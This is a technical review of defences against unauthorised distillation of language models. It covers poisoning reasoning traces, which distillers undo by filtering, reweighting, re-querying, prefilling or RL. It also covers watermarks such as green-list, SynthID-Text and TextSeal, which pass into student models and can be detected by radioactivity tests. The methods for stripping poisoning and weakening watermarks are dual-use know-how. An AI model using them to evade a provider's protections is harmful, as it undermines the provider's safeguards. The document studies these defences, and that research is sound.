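| 20 | 3.00 | 1.16 |
| 30 | 2.56 | 1.06 |

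GSM8K traces are short, so removing 20 sentences leaves almost nothing. Antidistillation sampling also scored poorly on GSM8K, but the comparison may be unfair. Hartman and colleagues' teacher got only 39% of the answers right at a λ of 0.08, while in Libon and colleagues' tests the same teacher got at least 70% right up to a λ of 0.107. The two teams may have scored answers differently.

TARS is meant to be hard to detect, and on some measures it is. The edited traces stay close in meaning to the originals when few sentences are deleted. But the gaps make the text less predictable. Removing up to five sentences from MATH traces raised perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model, by 24%. Antidistillation sampling at its mildest setting raised it by 2%, so a distiller who filtered by perplexity might catch TARS more easily. Asking the same question four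 times and keeping the longest answer did not help against TARS.

The abstract of *Protecting the Trace*, an ICML 2026 paper, describes a similar method called TraceGuard. It also works on finished traces without a proxy student, and it poisons the sentences that matter most to the teacher's reasoning. Libon and colleagues cite *Hiding in Plain Sight* under the name Trace-Guard, so the two papers probably describe versions of one method.

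TARS comes close to hiding the reasoning altogether when enough sentences are removed. In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) tested hiding all the reasoning, along with eight other simple defences, on a student fine-tuned on 10,000 answers. Removing the reasoning cut the student's score on 500 MATH problems from 67.8% to 31.4% but did not harm its coding. The other defences did little. When Jiang replaced 30% of the answers with wrong ones, maths and coding scores barely moved, and a chat score fell from 8.2 to 7.6. After heavy paraphrasing, the student was slightly better at maths than without any defence.

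These results are hard to interpret because the student was already a capable model and may have had little left to learn. If so, training on answers without reasoning may have taught it to skip steps it could already do, and a distiller could probably undo this with more training.

### Cleaning the traces and asking again

Most of these comparisons assume a distiller that sends each prompt once and trains on whatever comes back. Libon and colleagues argue that calling a defence broken or unbroken means little without specifying the distiller. They specify how many queries it can make, how many different prompts it has, and what the API allows it to do. They set no limit on the work it does on its own computers, because the provider can't restrict it.

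They then varied these conditions for antidistillation sampling on GSM8K, with the original models and 5,231 prompts. First they deleted repeated passages from the traces, which takes no extra queries. In the original test, strong poisoning had pushed the student below its score without distillation. Once the repetitions were removed, the student beat its score without distillation at every setting where the teacher kept at least 70% accuracy.

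Next, they let the distiller repeat questions that the teacher had answered wrongly. With twice as many queries as prompts, the student recovered almost fully at the three mildest of the five settings. Libon and colleagues point out that an honest customer who gets a wrong answer will also ask again, so a fair test should give the distiller at least as many attempts as a customer needs on average. Stronger poisoning makes everyone ask more often, so by this standard it also gives the distiller more attempts, which partly offsets its effect. The student nearly recovered at the stronger settings too.

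Some providers' APIs let a customer write the beginning of the model's answer. Fixing a single word at the start this way raised student accuracy by about another five points, and with more queries the student almost fully recovered at every setting. Anthropic removed this feature starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, but DeepSeek still offered it.

Distillers can re-ask the questions that got wrong answers only if they can tell which answers are wrong. This is easy for school maths but much harder for legal advice or essays. Deleting repetitive text doesn't require knowing which answers are wrong, but there is less to delete when a defence produces fluent text, as the adapter does.

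### Weighting the traces

In *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), the distiller gives each trace a weight in training instead of keeping or discarding it as a filter would. The weight is proportional to exp(−ηΔ), where η sets how selective the distiller is and Δ is the harm estimate from antidistillation sampling, computed for a whole trace instead of a single token. If η is 1 and three traces have Δ values of −1, 0 and 2, they get just over 70%, about 26% and less than 4% of the weight, respectively.

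So the distiller can use the provider's own formula against the provider. The distiller also has better information, because it can recompute Δ on the actual student as the student learns, while the provider has only a fixed proxy. However, the distiller needs some reliable solutions of its own to measure the task loss, and extra computation for the gradients.

The same analysis gives the provider a cheaper defence. Allouah and colleagues replace the gradient with a simple gap, which is how much likelier the teacher finds a token than the proxy does. Suppressing tokens with a large gap leads to

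P(y) ∝ q(y)^(1−γ) · p(y)^γ

where q is the teacher's probability, p is the proxy's, and γ lies between 0 and 1. They call this Product-of-Experts. Suppose the teacher prefers one step to another by four to one and the proxy has the opposite preference. With γ at 0.65, the odds become 4^0.35 × (1/4)^0.65, or about 0.66 to one, so the text will now more often follow the proxy. DOGe pushes the teacher away from what a student would write, while Product-of-Experts pulls it closer, so that the student has less to learn.

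Allouah and colleagues tested both defences with the same teacher, proxy and student as in the original experiments. The naive student in this table trains on all traces equally, and the adaptive one uses the weights:

| Task and defence | Teacher | Naive student | Adaptive student | Generation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, none | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1× |
| GSM8K, antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
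| GSM8K, Product-of-Experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |
| MATH, none | 62% | 15% | 15% | 1× |
| MATH, antidistillation sampling | 61% | 9% | 13% | 3.9× |
| MATH, Product-of-Experts | 60% | 9% | 13% | 2.3× |

On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling lowers the teacher's score by 5 points and the naive student's by 23, but the adaptive student's by only 5. The provider's customers therefore lose as much accuracy as the distiller does. Product-of-Experts does slightly better, lowering the adaptive student's score by 7 points and the teacher's by about 6, and its traces are easier to check. On MATH, both defences lower the adaptive student's score by about 2 points and the teacher's by a similar amount or less, but the student started at only 15%.

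Simple filtering helped the distiller less than weighting did. Allouah and colleagues also found that trace rewriting could seriously reduce trace quality. They treat their results as a lower bound on what a distiller can recover, because their distiller did not send extra queries or change any text.

### Adding reinforcement learning

The tests so far stop after fine-tuning, but DeepSeek's recipe for R1 alternated fine-tuning with RL. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, by Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, extends the tests to the RL stage.

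Javaheri and colleagues first checked whether a distiller would want to use both distillation and RL. They trained eight small and mid-sized models on maths questions, and RL alone beat distillation alone on seven of them. The exception was a maths model that tended to write code and make up the code's output, a habit that RL reinforced. Distillation followed by RL worked best for all five models on which they had the resources to test it. Llama-3.2-3B, for example, reached 24.3% with RL alone and 30.5% with both.

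Their explanation is that distillation makes the student able to solve more problems at least occasionally, given many attempts, and RL then makes it solve them reliably. This would also explain why RL could repair a poisoned student. RL can reward a solution that the student finds only once in fifty attempts, even if the student would have found it more often without the poisoning.

For the main test, the student was Qwen2.5-0.5B. Its teacher was Qwen2.5-1.5B after RL, and the proxy was Qwen2.5-3B. Antidistillation sampling ran at three strengths, which cost the teacher 10%, 30% and 86% of its accuracy in relative terms. The scores are averages over three maths benchmarks (GSM8K, MATH500 and Minerva Math):

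| Traces used for distillation | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3% | 40.3% |
| Unaltered | 38.0% | 40.6% |
| Low poisoning (teacher loses 10%) | 34.9% | 40.8% |
| Mild poisoning (teacher loses 30%) | 30.7% | 41.3% |
| High poisoning (teacher loses 86%) | 13.1% | 34.3% |

Mild poisoning lowered the student's score by about 7 points before RL, but the gap disappeared after RL. Only heavy poisoning did lasting damage, and it cut the teacher's accuracy by 86%, so no customer would pay to use that teacher.

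However, RL without any distillation already brought the student to 40.3%. Unaltered traces added just 0.3 points, so a defence had almost no gain to remove. A similar run elsewhere in the paper gives 41.6% for unaltered traces followed by RL, a point higher than here, so differences this small mean little. The averages therefore show that low and mild poisoning did no lasting harm to this student, but not that poisoned traces were as useful as clean ones, because the clean ones barely helped.

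The Minerva Math results, taken separately, are better evidence. The student scored 36.9% with only RL and about 39% with distillation first, whether the traces were unaltered, lightly poisoned or mildly poisoned. So distillation helped on these problems, and the poisoning didn't remove the benefit.

Javaheri and colleagues repeated the experiment with a Llama-3.2-3B student, a Qwen2.5-7B teacher and harder questions, and got a different result:

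| Traces used for distillation | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.1% | 24.3% |
| Unaltered | 18.5% | 27.9% |
| Low poisoning | 17.1% | 22.3% |
| Mild poisoning | 14.0% | 21.4% |

Here RL widened the gap. Low poisoning reduced the student's score by 1.4 points before RL and by 5.6 points after it. Both poisoned students ended up worse than one that had never seen the teacher's traces.

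Javaheri and colleagues suggest that the student may have had a worse teacher, and they accept that antidistillation sampling can work in some cases. But a provider wouldn't much care whether its defence worked by poisoning the student or by teaching it badly. This second experiment is arguably the more realistic one, because the student came from a different model family than the teacher and unaltered traces raised its score 3.6 points above what RL alone achieved. Although the experiment covers only one pair of models, its result means that the paper's title claims more than its experiments support.

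In the second experiment, when the settings were weak enough that the teacher lost less than 10% of its accuracy, the student lost none, even before RL. This is a much worse trade-off than in the original experiments. Javaheri and colleagues think that even a 10% loss would probably be too much for a provider to accept. If they are right, no provider would use the settings whose effects survived RL.

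Summarising traces may protect against distillation less than it seems to. In the same paper, students trained with the help of summarised traces did about as well after RL as students trained on full traces.

### Would the same happen to a real distiller?

The students in the RL experiments on poisoned traces all had 3 billion weights or fewer, while the companies in the US allegations train models hundreds of times larger. Poisoned traces may matter less for a larger student, because it may already find good solutions often enough for RL to work. But a larger student may also learn the poison more thoroughly, as Ma and colleagues' result on stronger students suggests.

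The experiments also cover only mathematics, where a program can check the answer. RL should be able to repair a student in other areas with automatic checks, such as code with tests. It is harder to see how RL would repair a poisoned writing style or poor judgement in a long conversation, because the distiller would need some other source of rewards. The provider's own model could supply them, as Anthropic says Claude did for DeepSeek.

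A degrading defence could still deter a company that distils to avoid RL. RL takes more computation than any other part of a model's later training, so the company would lose most of the saving if it had to run RL after all. But a company that was going to run RL anyway needs little or no extra computation, because in the Qwen experiment poisoned students caught up with the others under the same RL settings. Sending every query twice doubles both the distiller's bill and the traffic that the provider can look for.

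Researchers have not yet tested any of the newer methods against everything they have tried on antidistillation sampling. Dao and colleagues list paraphrasing and checking traces for correctness as open problems for the adapter, and their tests follow the original procedure, which ends with fine-tuning. Ma and colleagues likewise limit their claims to fine-tuning. The most useful missing experiment would pair a larger student that gains a lot from distillation even after RL with a defence mild enough for customers to tolerate.

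### Defences across many queries

Javaheri and colleagues doubt that any change to individual answers can solve the problem. A researcher may ask for the steps of a proof to use them, and a distiller may ask for the same steps to train on them, so leaving any out hurts both. Javaheri and colleagues make an exception for narrow fields where refusing to answer is acceptable to the provider. Anthropic's restrictions on cybersecurity questions reportedly stopped one attempt to distil those skills from Claude Fable 5.

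They argue instead for defences that examine queries in batches, because a hundred thousand related maths questions might reveal something about the person asking that a single question can't. Such a defence could also catch a distiller who uses the provider's model only to grade a student model's attempts. Distillers make this difficult by spreading their queries over many accounts and locations. Public reports suggest that providers have mostly recognised campaigns after the fact.

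A provider can act on batches without first identifying anyone. Hartman and colleagues describe a proposal by Diao and colleagues, lossless anti-distillation sampling, that uses the same randomness for similar prompts from different accounts. Each customer sees a normal answer, but a distiller who pools answers from thousands of accounts gets less variety than independent samples would give. Repeating a question through another account may return the same mistake.

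This might hold up better under RL than poisoning does. If Javaheri and colleagues are right that distillation mainly gives a student a wider range of solutions, and that RL then narrows that range, RL would not supply the variety the distiller failed to collect. But a distiller with enough different prompts may not need several answers to each.

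## How does a watermark pass from a teacher's outputs into a student?

A distiller can often use filtering, extra queries or RL to undo a defence that degrades the student. A watermark only has to leave a bias in the student's word choice that the provider can detect with its secret key, so it can work without making the student worse.

Some providers already watermark their text for another reason, to help people recognise AI writing. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), future Claude models will carry a watermark to comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* specifies that this applies to models launched in the EU on or after 2 August 2026. A distiller who collects text from these models also collects the watermark.

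### The green-list watermark

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed one of the simplest designs. Before the model draws each token, the provider's software takes these steps:

1. Combine the secret key with the token or tokens just before this position, known as the window. A hash function turns them into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same key and window.
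2. Use that number to split the vocabulary at random into a green list, which contains a fixed share γ of all tokens, and a red list with the rest.
3. Add a constant δ to the logit of every green token.
4. Turn the logits into probabilities as usual and draw a token.

If three candidate tokens have logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If only the second is green, adding a bonus of δ = 2 to its logit changes the probabilities to about 0.26, 0.71 and 0.04. But if the first token's logit were 10, the bonus would only lower its probability from 0.9998 to 0.999. The bonus therefore has a large effect where several tokens are plausible and almost none where one token is almost certain. Kirchenbauer and colleagues considered banning red tokens outright, but then a model could not write "Obama" after "Barack" whenever "Obama" was red.

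To check a text, the provider recomputes the lists with the key and counts the green tokens, without running the model. One sample of 36 tokens, with γ at 0.25, had 28 green tokens, compared with the 9 expected by chance. The probability of a result at least this extreme without a watermark (the p-value) was about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴. With passages of 200 tokens, Kirchenbauer and colleagues detected 98.4% of watermarked texts at a threshold that would wrongly flag about 3 in 100,000 unwatermarked texts. Most of the texts they missed had left the model little choice of tokens, such as passages it had memorised.

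### SynthID-Text's tournament

Google uses another design, SynthID-Text, in its Gemini models, and Claude's watermark is a version of it. As Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe it, the software leaves the logits alone and holds a knockout tournament between candidate tokens:

1. Hash the key and the last few tokens (four in their experiments) into a seed.
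2. Use the seed to give every token in the vocabulary a random-looking score of 0 or 1 for each round of the tournament.
3. Draw candidates from the model's own distribution, allowing repeats. Three rounds need eight candidates.
4. Pair the candidates at random. In each pair, the one with the higher score for that round goes through, and a coin toss settles ties. Continue with the next round's scores until one candidate remains, and write that token.

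Most of the experiments used 30 rounds, which would require drawing more than a billion candidates. In practice, software can instead calculate how each round changes the probabilities.

Anthropic gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and", where either "overcast" or "grey" would do. Suppose the model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the tournament has one round. If only "overcast" has a score of 1, it wins unless both candidates are "grey", which happens with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The four equally likely ways of scoring the two words give:

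| Score of "overcast" | Score of "grey" | Probability of writing "overcast" | Probability that the written word has a score of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Average | | 0.60 | 0.62 |

The average in the third column equals the model's original probability. A watermark is "distortion-free" in this basic sense when every token, averaged over all possible seeds, is exactly as likely as it would be without the watermark. Detection is possible because the average in the last column is above the 0.5 expected by chance. If the model had given "overcast" a probability of 0.99, that average would have been only 0.505. A watermark therefore needs places where several words would fit. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" is right, so there is no choice for the watermark to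 influence. Anthropic says that code also carries less of the watermark than most other text.

Dathathri and colleagues note that larger models tend to be more certain of the next word, and that RL from human feedback can make them more certain still. This certainty weakens the watermark, so the outputs of the teachers that distillers most want to copy may carry the faintest watermark per token.

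The green-list design is not distortion-free. With the same two words and a δ of 2, the average probability of "overcast" over the four possible colourings is about 0.57, so the watermark shifts the text slightly towards less likely words.

Even a watermark that preserves the probability of each token can distort a whole answer. If the same window comes up twice, it produces the same seed, so the watermark favours the same words again and can make the model keep repeating the same text. SynthID-Text avoids this by switching the watermark off for any window it has already used in that answer.

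Google tested this version on nearly 20 million live Gemini responses. The rate of thumbs-up ratings differed by 0.01% between watermarked and ordinary answers, which is well within the range expected by chance. On a model with 7 billion weights, the tournament slowed generation by 0.57% and the green list by 0.28%. Antidistillation sampling roughly doubles the computation.

### Why training copies the bias

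A distortion-free watermark preserves the model's probabilities only on average over many seeds. A distiller normally gets text made with a single key, so the watermark favours the same words every time a given window occurs. Suppose the window is two tokens long and the key favours "overcast" after "cold and", as in the third row of the table. When the options are the two words in that row, the teacher will write "overcast" 84% of the time instead of 60%. Fine-tuning brings the student's probabilities closer to the frequencies in its training text, whether those frequencies come from the key or from the meaning of the sentence, so the student also moves towards 84%.

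The student learns many small, separate biases, each tied to a window that occurred in the training text, rather than the key itself. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) point out in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* that the green lists of different windows are unrelated, so a bias learned after "cold and" doesn't carry over to "warm and".

Watermarks with short windows should pass into students more easily, because each window comes up more often in training and again in the test. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 50,000 one-token windows but 2.5 billion two-token ones. In an experiment by Sander and colleagues, one-token windows gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁴⁴ on the student, two-token windows about 10⁻¹⁰, and four-token windows only about 0.04. All three watermarks were easy to detect in the teacher's own text. The test used a fairly small sample of the student's text,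 so a larger sample might still have revealed the four-token watermark. Even so, a watermark chosen to label AI writing may not be the best one for catching distillers.

The training settings matter too. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) gives the general rule that the better a model fits watermarked text, the more of the bias it memorises. Sander and colleagues measured this on students trained entirely on watermarked answers:

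| Change in training | p-value before the change | p-value after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate ten times higher | 10⁻³² | 10⁻⁵⁸ |
| Four passes over the data instead of one | 10⁻²¹ | 10⁻³⁵ |
| A small set of added weights (Q-LoRA) instead of all weights | 10⁻³² | 10⁻¹¹ |
| 13 billion weights instead of 7 billion | 10⁻³² | 10⁻³³ |

So a distiller who trains harder to get more out of the answers also makes the watermark easier to find.

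### Testing a suspected student

Sander and colleagues call this effect radioactivity, a term they took from earlier work on images. By their definition, a dataset is α-radioactive if a statistical test can reject, with a p-value below α, the hypothesis that the suspect model was not trained on that dataset. A teacher is α-radioactive if the test can likewise reject the hypothesis that the suspect was not trained on the teacher's outputs. A smaller α means stronger radioactivity.

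The most sensitive version of the test requires the suspect model's weights, which the provider can simply download if the developer has released them:

1. Take watermarked text that the teacher wrote, preferably text that the suspect may have trained on.
2. Run the suspect on this text. At every position, record which token it predicts next, given the teacher's text up to that point.
3. Use the key and the preceding tokens to work out whether the predicted token is green.
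4. Count the green predictions, leaving out repeats, and compare the total with chance.

With access to the suspected student's weights, the provider can run the model on the teacher's text instead of having it generate its own. This recreates the token windows in which the student might have learned the watermark's bias. Without the weights, the provider has to score text that the student generates, which gives a weaker signal.

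The test must exclude repeats, or it could count copying as evidence of training on the teacher's outputs. Suppose the teacher's text contains "cold and overcast" twice. At the second occurrence, even a model that was never trained on those outputs will probably predict "overcast", because it can copy the word from earlier in the text. The word is also likely to be green, since a watermarked teacher wrote it. The test therefore skips any window that appeared earlier in the suspect's input. It also counts each combination of window and predicted token only once across all texts, because the key always gives that combination the same colour, so repeats add no new evidence.

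Sander and colleagues checked these rules on models that had not been trained on watermarked text, for which the p-value should average 0.5. It averaged 0.46 with both rules, but 0.05 when they only removed duplicate combinations. In the version of the test that scores generated text, the average fell below 10⁻³⁰, so the test would have given very strong evidence against an innocent developer.

The comparison with chance uses the formula that Kirchenbauer and colleagues gave for ordinary watermark detection:

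z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

T is the number of tokens scored and G is the number of green ones. The top of the fraction is the surplus of green tokens over chance, and the bottom is the standard deviation, which measures how much the count would typically vary by luck. Suppose half of all tokens are green by chance and a student picks green 52% of the time. The result depends on how many tokens the provider scores:

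| Tokens scored | Green tokens | Expected by chance | Standard deviation | z | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 520 | 500 | 15.8 | 1.3 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 5,200 | 5,000 | 50 | 4 | 0.00003 |
| 100,000 | 52,000 | 50,000 | 158 | 12.6 | below 10⁻³⁶ |

Over 1,000 tokens, one in ten models not trained on the teacher's outputs would pick green at least as often as a student that picks it 52% of the time. Over 10,000 tokens, only about one in 30,000 would. z grows with the square root of the number of tokens, so detecting a bias half as large takes four times as many. A student that picked green 51% of the time would reach a z of 4 only after 40,000 tokens.

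Sander and colleagues had a teacher, Meta's Llama-2-chat-7B, write 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers with a green-list watermark. They trained a student, the older Llama-1-7B, on this text mixed with unwatermarked text from the same teacher, and varied the watermarked share. They needed about 100 tokens to detect the watermark in the teacher's own text, but scored 225,000 tokens to look for it in the student, whose weights they had. When 5% of the training data was watermarked, the p-value was below 10⁻⁵, even though none of the test text had been in that data. When the provider had a record of exactly which answers the student had trained on, 1% was enough for a p-value below 10⁻³⁰.

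The watermark had no significant effect on the student's benchmark scores. But most of the scores hardly changed with any fine-tuning, so this isn't strong evidence that a student learns as well from watermarked text as from ordinary text.

### TextSeal and the distillation of reasoning

*TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested distillation on reasoning traces, with students that did learn a lot. TextSeal is a watermark from Meta based on an older one called Gumbel-max. In Gumbel-max, the key and the window give each token a random-looking number R between 0 and 1, and the software picks the token with the highest value of R^(1/p), where p is the token's probability. For example, if "overcast" has a p of 0.6 and an R of 0.5, its value is 0.32. If "grey" has a p of 0.4 and an R of 0.7, its value is 0.41, so the software picks "grey".

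Gumbel-max preserves the probability of each token on average, but with a fixed key it always gives the same answer to the same prompt. TextSeal restores some variety by choosing at random between two keys for each token. In the distillation experiment, it used the first key 90% of the time.

The teacher was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. It wrote solutions to 5,000 maths problems that the student, Qwen2.5-3B, could not solve by itself. The teacher did this four times, once with each of three watermarks and once with none. All three watermarks used a three-token window. Sander and colleagues kept only finished traces without heavy repetition, and removed those whose answers a checker found to be wrong. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of the student on each set and tested it on GSM8K:

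| Watermark on the traces | Traces kept | Student's accuracy | p-value on the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| No distillation | – | 64.5% | – |
| None | 2,400 | 75.5% | – |
| SynthID-Text | 2,408 | 75.2% | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Gumbel-max | 1,991 | 78.8% | 2 × 10⁻²⁵ |
| TextSeal | 2,352 | 79.9% | 2 × 10⁻³⁶ |

All three watermarks passed into the students, and none meaningfully reduced their accuracy. The students trained on Gumbel-max and TextSeal traces scored higher than the one trained on unwatermarked traces, but this was probably mostly luck. When Sander and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,991 traces for every student, the one trained on unwatermarked traces rose from 75.5% to 78.8% despite having less data, so differences of a few points mean little here.

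The p-values also don't reliably show which watermark is best. The TextSeal test gives extra weight to positions where the model had more choice, and the other two tests do not. With equal amounts of training data, Gumbel-max left the strongest signal. The paper gives a second p-value for TextSeal, 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹⁰, in a comparison of token-weighting methods that appears to use the same setup. Both p-values are far below any reasonable significance threshold, but the gap between them is a reason not to rely on the exact exponents.

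The Gumbel-max watermark gave a strong signal, but it made the teacher get stuck in loops more often, so only 40% of its traces passed the filter, compared with 48% of the unwatermarked ones. A paying customer would have received the failed traces too. TextSeal largely avoided this problem, with 47% passing. In a separate blind comparison of 6,000 pairs of answers, human raters preferred the TextSeal answer 643 times and the ordinary one 620 times, and the rest were ties.

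The watermark in this experiment survived a filter similar to one a careful distiller would use. Watermarked traces are as good as any others, so a quality filter wouldn't single them out. Antidistillation sampling, by contrast, leaves visible oddities that a distiller can look for and remove.

However, the experiment favoured the provider in other ways. In each watermarked run, all the student's training traces came from a single watermarked teacher, and the test used those same traces, so the provider knew exactly what the student had trained on. The teacher sampled at temperature 1.0, which leaves more room for a watermark to affect the choice of token than a lower temperature would. The student had no RL or other training between distillation and the test. The 2024 results suggest that a watermark can still be detected when watermarked text is a small part of the training data and the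 provider has no copy of that data, but those results are for short answers and a two-token window.

### Watermarks that the test cannot use

Some watermarks that a provider can detect in text are unsuitable for testing a student. In *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning*, Huang, Shao and Baluta (2025) trained small models on data from 30 simulated participants, two of whom used watermarked text. With a green-list watermark, the p-value was about 2 × 10⁻⁸ on a model with 410 million weights. With a distortion-free watermark (KTH-ITS), the p-value stayed at about 0.5 for every model they tried.

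Huang and colleagues link this to KTH-ITS being harder to detect in general. Its design may also explain the result, because KTH-ITS takes its random numbers from a list fixed in advance instead of computing them from the preceding words. After the same words, it can therefore favour "overcast" in one place and "grey" in another. These preferences should roughly cancel out in a large training set, leaving the student no consistent preference to learn.

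A more serious problem would be a watermark that caused the radioactivity test to flag models that weren't trained on the teacher's outputs. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (Fernandez, Sander and colleagues, 2025) studied several designs, including WaterMax, which generates several ordinary versions of each passage and keeps the one that scores highest under the key. In principle, this selection could cause such false alarms.

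A passage gets a high score if the natural next words happen to score well after the windows it contains. Any competent model that reads the passage will tend to predict those words, so its predictions could also score well, even if it never trained on the teacher's outputs. With a green list, the software colours words without regard to how natural they are, so such a model should score no better than chance.

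The choice of key can also make p-values inaccurate. Some word combinations are much more common than others, and a key may happen to favour the common ones. Fernandez and colleagues found that removing repeats may not fully correct for this, so p-values can be too low or too high even for unwatermarked text. They tried 50 keys for each setup, kept the one whose p-values on ordinary text were closest to what chance would produce, and then checked the false-alarm rates on 1.5 million Wikipedia documents. A provider that wants to test students later would have to choose its key this way before it serves any watermarked text, because it can't change the key in answers that distillers have already collected.

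### The watermark as an inherited trait

A watermark that passes into a student is a small trait that the student's developer didn't choose and can't test for directly without the key. The developer also has little reason to suspect it, since the student performs as well as it would have without the watermark. Ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's answers is enough to pass the watermark on, so the provider doesn't need access to the student's training.

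However, the trait is just a set of slight preferences between words that would do equally well, and each preference applies only after particular windows. The provider chooses the key, but the hash function determines which words are favoured, so the provider doesn't choose what the student will prefer. A watermark couldn't, for example, teach the student to prefer one company's products, because that preference would have to hold across many differently worded conversations, and a watermark doesn't generalise in this way.

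## What can a watermark found in a rival model prove?

A provider that detects its watermark in a competitor's model has learned something about that model's training data. An accusation of unauthorised distillation goes further. It makes claims about how much of the provider's text the competitor used, whether it did so on purpose, and where it got the text. A positive test supports some of these claims much better than others:

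| Claim | Support from a positive test | What else the provider would need |
|---|---|---|
| The training data contained marked text | Strong, if the test rarely flags innocent models | Results on models that cannot have seen the text |
| It contained a lot of marked text | Some, depending on the test | Details of the developer's training methods |
| The developer used the text deliberately | Weak | Evidence against an accidental source, such as the open web |
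| A named company got the text through named accounts | None, if every customer's text carries the same mark | Account, payment and network records |

### From marked text to deliberate distillation

A very low p-value doesn't mean the training data contained a lot of marked text. In one of Sander and colleagues' 2024 experiments, 5% of the student's training data was always marked, but the p-value ranged from about 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻³⁰, depending on how much of the test text the student had trained on.

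A developer can also train on marked text unintentionally. Sander and colleagues point out that people hired to write training examples sometimes use ChatGPT. The open web is a larger source. Anthropic marks text from supported Claude models worldwide, and the mark remains when someone copies the text to a web page. According to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026), even human writing that Claude only proofread or translated can trigger detection. Proofreading probably matters little, since Anthropic says a few corrections may not register. But a translated article carries the full mark because Claude generates every word of it.

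DeepSeek has already given this kind of explanation, saying that its base model had learned from web pages containing OpenAI models' answers. Any developer that collects web text after August 2026 can say the same about Claude. The explanation is less convincing if the signal is strong in material that rarely appears on the web, such as long reasoning traces, or if the developer did a lot of other training after using the web text, because later training weakens the mark. When Sander and colleagues fine-tuned a student again on human-written text, the p-value rose from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸.

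A developer might inherit some of the mark without ever using the original teacher, by training, perhaps with permission, on the outputs of another company's student model that carries it. In *DITTO*, An, Park and colleagues (2025) ran a SynthID-Text detector on creative writing by a student that had inherited the mark. The detector flagged 43% of the student's texts, compared with 6% before the student's training.

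### Tests with and without the weights

Several of the accused companies publish their models' weights, so a provider could use the more sensitive test, which examines a model's predictions on marked text. In a black-box test, the provider sees only the model's output and has to wait for the model to produce windows of text that also occurred in training.

In the 2024 experiments, the black-box test needed about 10% of the training data to be marked, compared with 5% for the test on weights. It also needed more text, scoring 600,000 tokens selected from about 1.5 million that the student generated. For a student trained on marked English text, the black-box p-value was below 10⁻⁵⁰ in English but between about 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻² in four other languages, which is weaker evidence.

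Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, describe a black-box test that doesn't need exact windows to recur. They found that marked text moves a student's weights in the usual direction for the task, plus a small distance in a direction specific to the key. The test looks for signs of that extra movement in the student's writing:

1. Choose a field, such as maths, and collect the suspect's answers to about 1,900 questions.
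2. Have the teacher answer 512 other questions from the same field under the real key, and again under each of 999 decoy keys that the provider has never used for customers.
3. For the suspect's answers and for each key's answers, compute the average gradient on a small model called the probe. This is the direction in which training on those answers would move the probe's weights.
4. Remove the 100 directions in which the gradients of unmarked models vary most, since these mainly reflect the task.
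5. Measure how closely the suspect's remaining gradient lines up with that of each key, and rank the 1,000 keys.

If the suspect never trained on text marked with the real key, that key should be no more likely than a decoy to come first. The p-value is

p = (1 + K) / (M + 1)

where M is the number of decoys and K is the number that score at least as high as the real key. If four of the 999 decoys do, p is 0.005. If none do, p is 0.001, the lowest value possible with that many decoys.

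For each window length, Chang and colleagues trained 1,200 students of 24 types, with up to 8.2 billion weights. At a threshold that should flag one innocent model in a thousand, the new test caught 79% of students with a one-token window and 45% with a three-token window, while the older black-box test caught 29% and 1.3%. In a smaller trial with SynthID-Text and three-token windows, the new test caught 78% and the older one 4%.

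The new test needs heavily marked training data. With three-token windows and a threshold of 1%, it did no better than chance when at most 10% of the traces were marked, but flagged over 90% of students once 75% of traces were marked. A positive result is therefore useful evidence that much of the training data was marked. In this setup, a student trained on heavily marked data was about ninety times as likely to be flagged as one trained on few marked traces. The test on weights can detect a small share of marked text, so it is worse at distinguishing heavy marking from light.

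The provider also has to ask about the right subject. Chang and colleagues tested 100 students, all distilled on one collection of maths problems, with questions from five sources. The table gives the share they caught at the 1% threshold:

| Test questions | New test, one-token window | New test, three-token window | Older test, one-token window | Older test, three-token window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
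| Same maths collection | 100% | 83% | 49% | 12% |
| MATH | 74% | 38% | 49% | 7% |
| GSM8K | 14% | 10% | 13% | 3% |
| Code | 5% | 4% | 19% | 2% |
| Chat | 1% | 1% | 4% | 4% |

Detection fell sharply even from one set of maths problems to another. On code with one-token windows, the older test did better. A provider that suspects broad distillation would have to run the test on many kinds of questions, and a negative result would not rule out distillation.

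Further training can also remove the mark from a student's writing. After more fine-tuning on unmarked code and science traces, the new test caught 1% of students with three-token windows. A test on the weights still caught 95%, but it used the exact traces that the students had trained on, which a provider would rarely have. RL weakened detection much less, and at least 93% of students were still caught. But the RL was very light, and in one comparison it moved the weights only about a hundredth as far as the extra fine-tuning did. These results are therefore weak evidence of what a company's full RL stage would do.

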